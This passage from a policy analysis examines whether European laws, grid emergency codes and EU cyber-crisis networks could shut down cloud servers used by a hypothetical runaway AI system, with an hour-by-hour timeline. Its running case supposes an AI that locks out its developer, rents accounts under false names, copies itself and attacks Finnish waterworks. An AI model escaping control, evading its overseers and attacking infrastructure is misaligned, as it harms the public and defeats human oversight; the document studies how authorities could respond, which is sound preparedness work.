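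This power is poorly suited to switching off computing in an emergency, for two reasons found in the consolidated text published by the Sejm (2026), the lower house of parliament. First, under Article 67g the order applies to an unspecified number of companies of a given type, so the minister could address all cloud providers but not one of them by name. Second, the order can impose only duties from a closed list of ten, such as installing a security patch, monitoring systems more closely, and preserving logs. None of the ten is a duty to stop providing a service or to close a customer's account.

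Three of the duties come close enough for officials to try them:

- A ban on using an ICT product or service whose vulnerability contributed to the incident. Hospitals could be told to stop using a flawed cloud service, but a cloud that works perfectly and hosts a dangerous customer has no such vulnerability.
- A restriction on network traffic coming into a company's infrastructure. This would help the victims shut the AI system out. It doesn't cover traffic going out, which is what the cloud company would have to block.
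- A ban on installing a particular version of some software. If the AI system was copying itself, the minister could forbid cloud companies to install it, though customers usually install their own software and the existing copies would keep running.

Before issuing an order, the minister must also analyse the threat, the order's likely effect and the burden on companies. Public bodies have up to 72 hours to supply information for this analysis, which is slow for responding to an AI system that is spreading, even if it is quick for a ministry. An order can last up to two years, which suggests the drafters were thinking of a flaw in widely used software that companies take months to fix.

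The protective orders will lapse if the Constitutional Tribunal finds them unconstitutional. President Karol Nawrocki signed the amendment on 19 February but asked the Tribunal to review several parts of it, including the orders and the fines, according to Clifford Chance's *Delayed Implementation of the NIS2 Directive* (2026). The orders were still in the consolidated text of July 2026.

### Spain's takeover power stops at the network

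Spain adopted Royal Decree-Law 14/2019 on 31 October 2019, after weeks of unrest in Catalonia in which protesters had coordinated through an app. The decree lets the government temporarily take over the management of electronic communications networks and services, or intervene in them, in exceptional situations that may affect public order, public security or national security. The power extends to any infrastructure, associated facility or level of the network necessary to restore order.

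Opponents called Spain's decree a "digital gag law". Catalan parties and digital rights groups objected that "public order" was vague enough to include an ordinary protest, and that ministers could act without asking a judge. The Catalan government challenged the decree in the Constitutional Court, which dismissed the case in 2023. By then Spain had replaced its telecoms law with *Ley 11/2022, de 28 de junio, General de Telecomunicaciones* (BOE, 2022), which kept the takeover power in Article 4. The article's heading refers to telecoms services for national security, defence, public security, road safety and civil protection.

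Cloud computing isn't an electronic communications service, because its main purpose is to process and store data rather than to carry signals. The best argument for covering a data centre is that it is an "associated facility", a term that in EU telecoms law includes buildings and equipment that support a network. If a site in Madrid houses a telecoms company's exchange, that part of the site could qualify, but the servers that an AI developer rents in the next room would not.

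The government could still take control of the lines into the building and cut the site off from the internet, but every other customer there would be offline too.

### Would Finland have to declare an emergency?

Finland matters more than Italy or Spain in the running case because some of the machines are there. Its main crisis law, the Ministry of Justice's *Emergency Powers Act* (2011), gives the authorities extra powers only after the government and the president have jointly declared "emergency conditions". These now include threats to the ICT services behind energy, water, health care, payments and transport. But the threat must paralyse vital functions substantially and on a large scale, or endanger society in a similarly severe way. An AI system that had cut off the water in Helsinki, Tampere and Turku might meet this test, but one that was attacking a handful of small waterworks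 would not.

Parliament normally has to approve the government's decree before anyone can use the powers. If waiting would significantly endanger the purpose of the Act, the government can apply them immediately for up to three months. It must then send the decree to Parliament within a week, and Parliament can repeal it.

A declaration activates only the powers that the Act lists for each sector, so ministers can't give any order they think necessary. Some of these powers are very specific. For banks, for example, the government can cap the number and size of transfers and limit the purposes for which they lend. The communications powers are meant to keep vital connections working, so closing a cloud customer's account would be an awkward use of them. Section 4 also rules out emergency powers whenever the authorities can control the situation with their regular ones.

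The government is reforming the current Act, and on 19 December 2025 it asked for comments on a working group's draft. In its reply, Valtiovarainministeriö (2026), the finance ministry, observed that information technology has turned from a support function into critical infrastructure since the Act was passed. The draft has a chapter on electronic communications, but its aim is again to safeguard services. One proposed power would make telecoms operators give certain users priority, which could worsen the service for others, but it would not extend to disconnecting a dangerous customer. Another respondent warned that the many assessments the draft requires would make it slow to apply in an emergency.

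The Finnish officials who wanted to isolate three accounts at two in the morning would therefore do better to call the police, who can seize servers and data in a criminal investigation without a declared emergency. As in Germany, though, seizure works better on physical servers than on cloud accounts.

### An unused law from 1952

In 2025 the Dutch government improvised with the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law that no minister had used before. On 30 September its economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the act against Nexperia, a chip maker in Nijmegen with a Chinese parent company, Wingtech, because the government feared that Nexperia's management was moving technology and production out of Europe. For up to a year, the company couldn't transfer assets, move intellectual property or make certain other changes without approval, and the minister could block or reverse its decisions,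 but its factories could keep producing.

The order took effect within a day, but its consequences were hard to control. On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, where the company finishes most of its chips. Carmakers in Europe and elsewhere began to run short of chips, and some cut production. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

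This law would be nearly useless to a minister who wanted to stop a cloud service. It covers goods and is meant to keep them available, so an order to switch something off would contradict that purpose. At most, the minister could treat the servers as goods and forbid the company to sell or move them, which might preserve evidence.

The case is still encouraging for a government without a suitable statute, because it shows that officials may find an old law and use it on a technology company very quickly. But they should also be cautious, because the Dutch order disrupted the supply of chips it was meant to protect. The company depended on a plant in another country, whose government could retaliate. A US-owned cloud company depends on engineers and systems in the United States in much the same way.

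### Could the grid company pull the plug?

Every member state has a plan for cutting off electricity users. Regulation 2017/2196, the EU network code on electricity emergencies and restoration, requires each transmission operator to draw up a system defence plan. These plans include two ways to disconnect users.

One way of cutting power is automatic. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when people use more power than the plants produce. In continental Europe, relays start to disconnect users when it drops to 49 hertz. They begin with at least 5% of the national load and continue in at least six steps, reaching about 45% at 48 hertz. The Nordic grid, which includes Finland, starts at a slightly lower frequency and is set to disconnect about 30% of the load. The cuts happen within seconds, on lines that engineers have chosen in advance.

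The other way is manual disconnection, under Article 22. The transmission operator tells the local distribution companies how much demand to shed, and they must shed it without undue delay. The operator may order this only to relieve overloaded lines or low voltage, or when there isn't enough power and help from neighbouring grids has fallen short. Before that point, operators will normally have called on reserves, imports and customers who are paid to reduce their use. Distribution companies then usually rotate the cuts, so each area is without power for about two hours at a time. Finland planned cuts like these for the winter of 2022–23 but didn't need them. The transmission operator must explain a manual disconnection to the energy regulator within 30 days.

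The plan must list "high priority" users and the conditions for disconnecting them. National lists typically start with hospitals and emergency services, and a French list from 1990 also includes safety signals and industrial plants where a power cut would be dangerous. A data centre may be protected because it serves such users, or just because it shares a power line with a hospital. A very large data centre often has its own connection, which makes it easier to cut off without affecting its neighbours.

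None of this lets a government single out a data centre because of what its computers are doing. The network code permits disconnection to save the grid. If the AI system were attacking power stations, the grid might well need to shed demand, but the plan would distribute the cuts by megawatts, regardless of which site was responsible. A minister who wanted the grid company to disconnect the Frankfurt site for any other reason would need to base the order on a different law, such as the general police power to avert danger.

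The site might also keep running. Large data centres have batteries that take over instantly and diesel generators that start within a minute. Suppose the Frankfurt site uses 100 megawatts and stores enough diesel for 48 hours. At about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, it burns

100,000 kW × 0.27 litres/kWh = 27,000 litres per hour,

so its tanks hold about 1.3 million litres. A two-hour rotating cut would use up 4% of that. On 28 April 2025, when the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed despite automatic disconnections, most large data centres there ran on their generators until the power came back.

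A longer power cut would eventually shut the site down, because a site this size needs about 22 tanker lorries of 30,000 litres every day and police can stop them. But the AI system would have had two days' notice by then. A power cut would immediately stop the machines in some halls built for AI training, which have no generators because a training run can resume from a saved copy. To stop the machines immediately anywhere else, the authorities would also have to order the data-centre operator to turn off the generators. That would require a legal power over the data centre, which they lacked when they turned to the grid company.

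### Direct powers and improvised ones

Italy has a direct power over hardware, though it may not extend beyond the listed networks. France has a power over listed operators, another that lets its own specialists intervene, and a court-approved doctrine for cases that neither covers. Germany's bill would give it the clearest power, because it would apply to the machine causing the danger, regardless of what kind of company runs it or whether that company is on a list.

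Spain could isolate a building by taking over its network connections. Poland could protect the victims but could not stop the source of the harm. Finland and the Netherlands would have to use laws beyond their intended purpose of keeping services running, or leave the matter to the police.

Italy and France have the stronger powers, but the AI system in the running case runs in Germany and Finland, so Italian and French orders would have no machines to act on. Without the new police power, German officials could only seize servers, and Finnish officials could do little else. To get a cloud account closed, both would depend on the company agreeing to close it after the police explained which equipment they would otherwise have to seize.

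## How would a shutdown across several countries be coordinated?

Governments could agree on a joint shutdown within hours through the Union's cyber crisis networks, but none of these networks can order a company to shut down. Each government would have to use its own powers, and the networks could at best coordinate the timing. In the running example, Finland could probably get the attacking servers on its territory isolated before the working day starts. Isolating the servers in Frankfurt would take longer, because the cloud company's supervisor is in Ireland and still has no NIS2 law to act under.

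### Networks without the power to give orders

Article 9 of the European Union's NIS2 Directive requires each member state to name a cyber crisis management authority and adopt a plan for large-scale incidents. An incident is large-scale if it causes more disruption than a member state can handle or has a significant impact on at least two member states. The plan must cover procedures, exercises, and the public and private bodies involved. A government could therefore use it to settle in advance who would call which cloud company in an emergency, but the plan doesn't give anyone new powers over those companies.

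Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which every member state must have, do the technical work. Under Article 15, their network can discuss and "where possible, implement a coordinated response" to an incident if the team from the country concerned asks. The individual teams issue warnings, analyse threats and help victims respond. Under Article 23(7), a team can, after consulting a company, require it to tell the public about a significant incident, but the directive doesn't let the team order the company to stop a service. When teams scan companies' publicly accessible systems for weaknesses, Article 11 forbids them to disrupt the companies' services.

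Article 16 sets up EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national crisis authorities. It assesses the consequences of large-scale incidents, proposes ways to limit them, and supports ministers' decisions. Cyprus led the network during a June 2026 exercise as part of its Council presidency, according to the Cypriot Digital Security Authority (2026). Ireland now holds the presidency, so it would probably chair the talks about a shutdown, even though it can't yet give the cloud company a binding instruction.

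The Council of the EU's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) explains how these bodies should work together. It is a non-binding recommendation, and member states keep "primary responsibility" for responding. Each network decides for itself whether to activate. Under the blueprint, governments should reduce an incident's impact at national level with "appropriate measures", which would include any decision to switch something off.

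Governments can also call on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which the Cyber Solidarity Act created as a pool of private incident-response companies. Under the blueprint, the reserve's services should arrive within 24 hours of a request. The companies could help a Finnish waterworks rebuild its systems, but they would need the cloud company's permission to enter the cloud company's own systems.

At the political level, countries could coordinate through the Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The country holding the presidency decides whether to activate it, without a vote, after consulting the Commission and the High Representative. It must activate the IPCR if a member state invokes the solidarity clause. In its lighter mode, the IPCR is used to share information. In full mode, the presidency convenes roundtables where participants can identify gaps in the response and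 invite EU bodies to fill them. German, Finnish and Irish ministers could use a roundtable to agree on a time for the shutdown, but each would still need someone in their own country with the power to order it.

Parts of this system are unfinished. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale for incidents. The Commission is due to propose a set of secure communication tools by the end of 2026, and the institutions and networks should agree on the set by the end of 2027. Until then, officials may have to plan a shutdown over channels that the AI system could be reading.

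### Who has to report, and by when?

NIS2 requires a company to submit three increasingly detailed reports after a significant incident. In the early warning, due within 24 hours, the company must indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The notification, due within 72 hours, adds a first assessment of the incident's severity and impact. The final report, due a month later, covers the likely cause and the countermeasures. If the incident is still going on by then, the company sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of handling the incident.

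The response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and must give advice on countermeasures if the company asks. Where an incident concerns several member states, the authorities should inform the other states and ENISA "without undue delay". The directive doesn't specify how many hours that allows.

In the running case, these duties fall on the victims, because the cloud company has nothing to report while its platform works normally. If the company obeyed an order to switch off a whole region, though, it would probably have to report the shutdown as an incident. Under a 2024 Commission regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

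The AI developer reports to a different authority, the Commission's AI Office. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to it without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets a deadline for the first report of two days if a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. The Finnish response team might hear from the waterworks days before the AI Office hears from the developer, or the other way round, and each would have only part of the information.

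The NIS2 reporting deadlines have not changed since they were adopted in 2022, but the reporting channel may. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, would have companies report through a single EU portal run by ENISA. It would keep the existing deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* that an EU-level reporting point would complicate the response to incidents.

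The objection largely succeeded. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) sets out its negotiating position, dated 21 October. That position would replace the portal with one entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with Parliament will begin once it has its own position. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2026) would require companies to report more about ransomware, including, if the authorities ask, any ransom they paid. Officials would not learn any sooner that an AI system had escaped under either change.

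### The running case, hour by hour

Suppose the AI system has rented extra accounts under false names, so its developer can't just ask the cloud company to close everything. The system attacks several Finnish waterworks from servers in Finland and Frankfurt. All times are Finnish.

| Time | Step | Provided by law or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 22:00 | The AI system locks out its developer, whose engineers try to regain control without telling anyone | Assumed |
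| Tuesday, 02:00 | The attack on the waterworks begins | Assumed |
| 02:40 | Staff at one waterworks notice and call the Finnish response team | Law requires a warning within 24 hours (NIS2, Article 23); the quick call is assumed |
| 04:00 | The team traces the attack to the cloud company and asks it to isolate the accounts, but the night staff refuse | Assumed; the request is voluntary |
| 05:00 | Finnish police prepare to seize the servers in Finland | Law allows seizure in a criminal investigation; the speed is assumed |
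| 05:30 | The company isolates the Finnish accounts to avoid losing the machines | Assumed |
| 06:00 | Finland informs Germany, Ireland and ENISA | Law (NIS2, Article 23(6)); the hour is assumed |
| 07:30 | The response teams' network and EU-CyCLONe activate | Law creates the networks, and each decides for itself; the speed is assumed |
| 09:00 | Germany asks Ireland to instruct the company to isolate the Frankfurt accounts | Law allows the request (NIS2, Article 37) |
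| 11:00 | Ireland replies that it has no such power and asks Germany to act instead | Assumed; Article 26(5) mentions such requests, but Ireland's right to make one is doubtful |
| 14:00 | The BSI orders the company to isolate the Frankfurt accounts | German law has the power (§ 61); using it on an Irish request is untested |
| 18:00 | Ireland, as Council presidency, activates the IPCR | Law lets it decide; the timing is assumed |
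| Wednesday, 02:40 | The waterworks' deadline for an early warning passes | Law (NIS2, Article 23) |
| Wednesday | The Commission requests that the developer restrict the model | Law (AI Act, Article 93); the speed is assumed |
| Friday, 02:40 | The waterworks' deadline for a full notification passes | Law (NIS2, Article 23) |
| The following week | The Council adopts an emergency regulation by qualified majority | Article 122 of the TFEU is the best legal basis, though contested; the speed is assumed from 2025 |
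| A month after the notification | The waterworks sends its final report | Law (NIS2, Article 23) |

The first delay comes before any European authority knows there is a problem. The developer has a strong incentive to try to fix it quietly overnight, and no law obliges the developer to phone a European cyber authority within minutes. If the system attacked nobody until Thursday, the authorities might lose three days in which closing the accounts would have been easy.

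The next delay is at the cloud company. An engineer who is called at four in the morning and asked to disconnect three paying customers would be right to doubt that the caller works for the Finnish state, since a criminal could make the same call. An agreed contact and a way to prove the caller's identity would save more time here than a new legal power.

Finland must then decide when to act, and the networks can't make that decision for it. If it acts alone at 05:30, the AI system may move its work to Frankfurt and continue. If it waits until both countries are ready, the system will be less able to move, but the waterworks will be under attack in the meantime. EU-CyCLONe could propose a common time, say 10:00, but it couldn't force Finland to wait or ensure that Germany was ready.

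The process could stall for days over the Frankfurt accounts, because the company could challenge the BSI's order in court, and seizing the servers might not stop the AI system from restarting elsewhere.

The company's consent would resolve most of these coordination problems, because its engineers can close the accounts in both countries at once. If the Finnish police persuade it at 05:30 to isolate the Frankfurt accounts as well, they don't need Ireland's help. The cross-border coordination may then happen within the company, with one manager instructing another to isolate the accounts.

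The timeline is optimistic about the authorities. If the waterworks used its full 24 hours, the response team took another 24 to reply, and Finland only then asked for the Cybersecurity Reserve, the outside experts could arrive after

24 + 24 + 24 = 72 hours

without anyone having missed a deadline. Finland may also have trouble getting its neighbours' attention. If only Finnish waterworks are suffering and Finland can cope, the incident isn't "large-scale", even though some of the attacking machines are in Germany. The networks can still exchange information about smaller incidents, but they do so voluntarily.

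### What the 2026 exercise tested

The EU rehearses cyber crises every two years in the Cyber Europe exercise. Some 5,000 experts took part on 10 and 11 June 2026 in the first EU-wide test of the blueprint, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). ENISA's *CE26 Player Guide* also lists digital infrastructure and public administration as targets. Luxembourg used the exercise to test its national crisis plan, according to its government's *Luxembourg participates in the pan-European cybersecurity exercise Cyber Europe 2026* (2026).

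Participants in the Cyber Europe 2026 exercise had to deal with ransomware at transport authorities and ticketing services, and with leaked passenger data, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. They also practised requesting help from the Cybersecurity Reserve, for the first time in a Cyber Europe exercise. ENISA planned to analyse the findings in after-action reports, which should show more clearly how long each step took.

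The scenario resembles the running case because an AI system could attack railways in the same way. But the players were mainly trying to restore services. A shutdown exercise would need a cloud company whose platform is working normally, a customer who may be innocent, a supervisor in another country, and someone to play the company's lawyer.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* that in September 2026 the European Court of Auditors criticised shortcomings in the response to major cyber incidents, including gaps in information sharing. Such gaps would hinder a joint shutdown more than an ordinary repair. A hospital can restore its own systems without knowing what is happening in other countries, but Finland can't choose the right moment to close its accounts unless it knows what Germany is about to do.

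### When a whole cloud region fails

Accidental outages give some idea of what an order to stop a whole region would do. On 20 October 2025 an Amazon Web Services region in northern Virginia failed for about 15 hours. A fault in an automated system had wiped the address record of a database service that many other services depend on. Amazon restored the record in under three hours, but the rest of the region took about 12 more to recover, partly because of the backlog of machines waiting to start.

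The Virginia failure also reached Britain, where Lloyds and Halifax customers had trouble using online banking and the tax authority's website was disrupted. A German minister who ordered the Frankfurt cloud region to stop for two hours should therefore expect the disruption to last much longer and to reach other countries. Customers who have paid for a backup in another region would suffer less, but some would discover that the backup also depended on Frankfurt.

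Hospitals are especially exposed because they can't postpone all their work. During the July 2022 heatwave, both data centres at Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust, broke down. Doctors had to work on paper, the trust postponed operations and appointments, and restoring all the systems took weeks. The trust owned these data centres, but patients would notice little difference if a hospital lost a rented one.

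A shutdown can disrupt public services just as badly. After a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon in September 2025, officials first counted 647 systems out of service. The fire had hit only 96 of them, and staff had switched off the other 551 as a precaution. The shutdown interrupted postal banking and online government services across the country, and recovery took weeks. Switching off the undamaged systems was probably right, as they might have overheated, but it increased the number of systems out of service almost sevenfold.

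Even cutting the power can be slow. When a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud burned down in Strasbourg in March 2021, the site had no single external power switch, and the fire service needed about three hours to get the electricity cut off. The fire and the shutdown of the neighbouring buildings took millions of websites offline. An authority that plans to cut the power as a last resort should find out beforehand where the switches are and who knows how to use them.

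### Stopping one customer instead

Closing one account normally does far less damage than shutting down a whole region, and it is easier to undo, because the company can reconnect a wrongly suspended customer without restarting the region.

Many people can depend on a single cloud subscription. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the subscription of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Members couldn't use their online accounts for about a week. The fund had copies at two Google locations and lost both, because the deletion applied to the whole subscription. A backup with another provider helped it recover.

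The accident shows why a suspension order should specify what happens to the data. An order to isolate the account and preserve its contents would stop the AI system's attack while protecting any innocent users and the evidence, whereas an order to close the account might lead the company's software to delete everything after a fixed period. Isolation can also be reversed if officials have identified the wrong customer, which is a real risk when they are acting in the middle of the night.

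Officials need only an address to switch off a data centre, but to isolate an account they need the company to match an attack to a customer and check what else that customer runs. If the AI system keeps opening new accounts, the company has to repeat this faster than the system can move to them. A sensible plan would be to isolate the known accounts first, then block the creation of new ones, and shut down the whole site only if both steps had failed. Meanwhile, officials would warn hospitals and banks so that they could move to their backups before the power went off.

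### Does the cyber plan fit a runaway AI?

The EU could use the blueprint to respond to an AI system that is attacking waterworks much as it would to a criminal gang doing the same, but the blueprint fits less well before the first attack. Its definition of a cyber crisis requires a large-scale incident that has escalated, and an AI system that has only locked out its operator falls well short of that. EU-CyCLONe also has to develop a common severity scale, which will be based on factors such as how many organisations an incident affects and how much damage it does. A very capable system that had escaped but not yet harmed anyone might therefore rank below an ordinary ransomware attack.

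The blueprint has no list of steps comparable to Gruetzemacher's three classes of response to an uncontrolled system, so officials would have to work out during the emergency when to move from closing accounts to disconnecting a site. EU-CyCLONe could use those classes as a starting point and add a measure of how hard the system would be to stop later.

The AI Office also needs a clearer role, because it may be the only public authority in Europe that has evaluated the model and knows what it can do. The blueprint's list of crisis actors includes the Commission, Europol and several military bodies, but doesn't name the AI Office separately. The Commission could bring the office into EU-CyCLONe's discussions as part of its own delegation. But the Commission is only an observer in that network, not a full member, unless a potential or ongoing large-scale incident is likely to have a significant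 impact on the sectors NIS2 covers.

A separate European plan for loss of control over AI could settle these questions, but it could also duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work. The Council's blueprint warns against such duplication in other sectors because it would complicate the existing system further. This is a good reason not to create a second crisis network, since the same few officials would have to attend both. The objection is weaker against an AI annex to the existing blueprint, which could name the AI Office's contact, list the cloud companies' night-time phone numbers, and set out what evidence an engineer should expect before disconnecting a customer.
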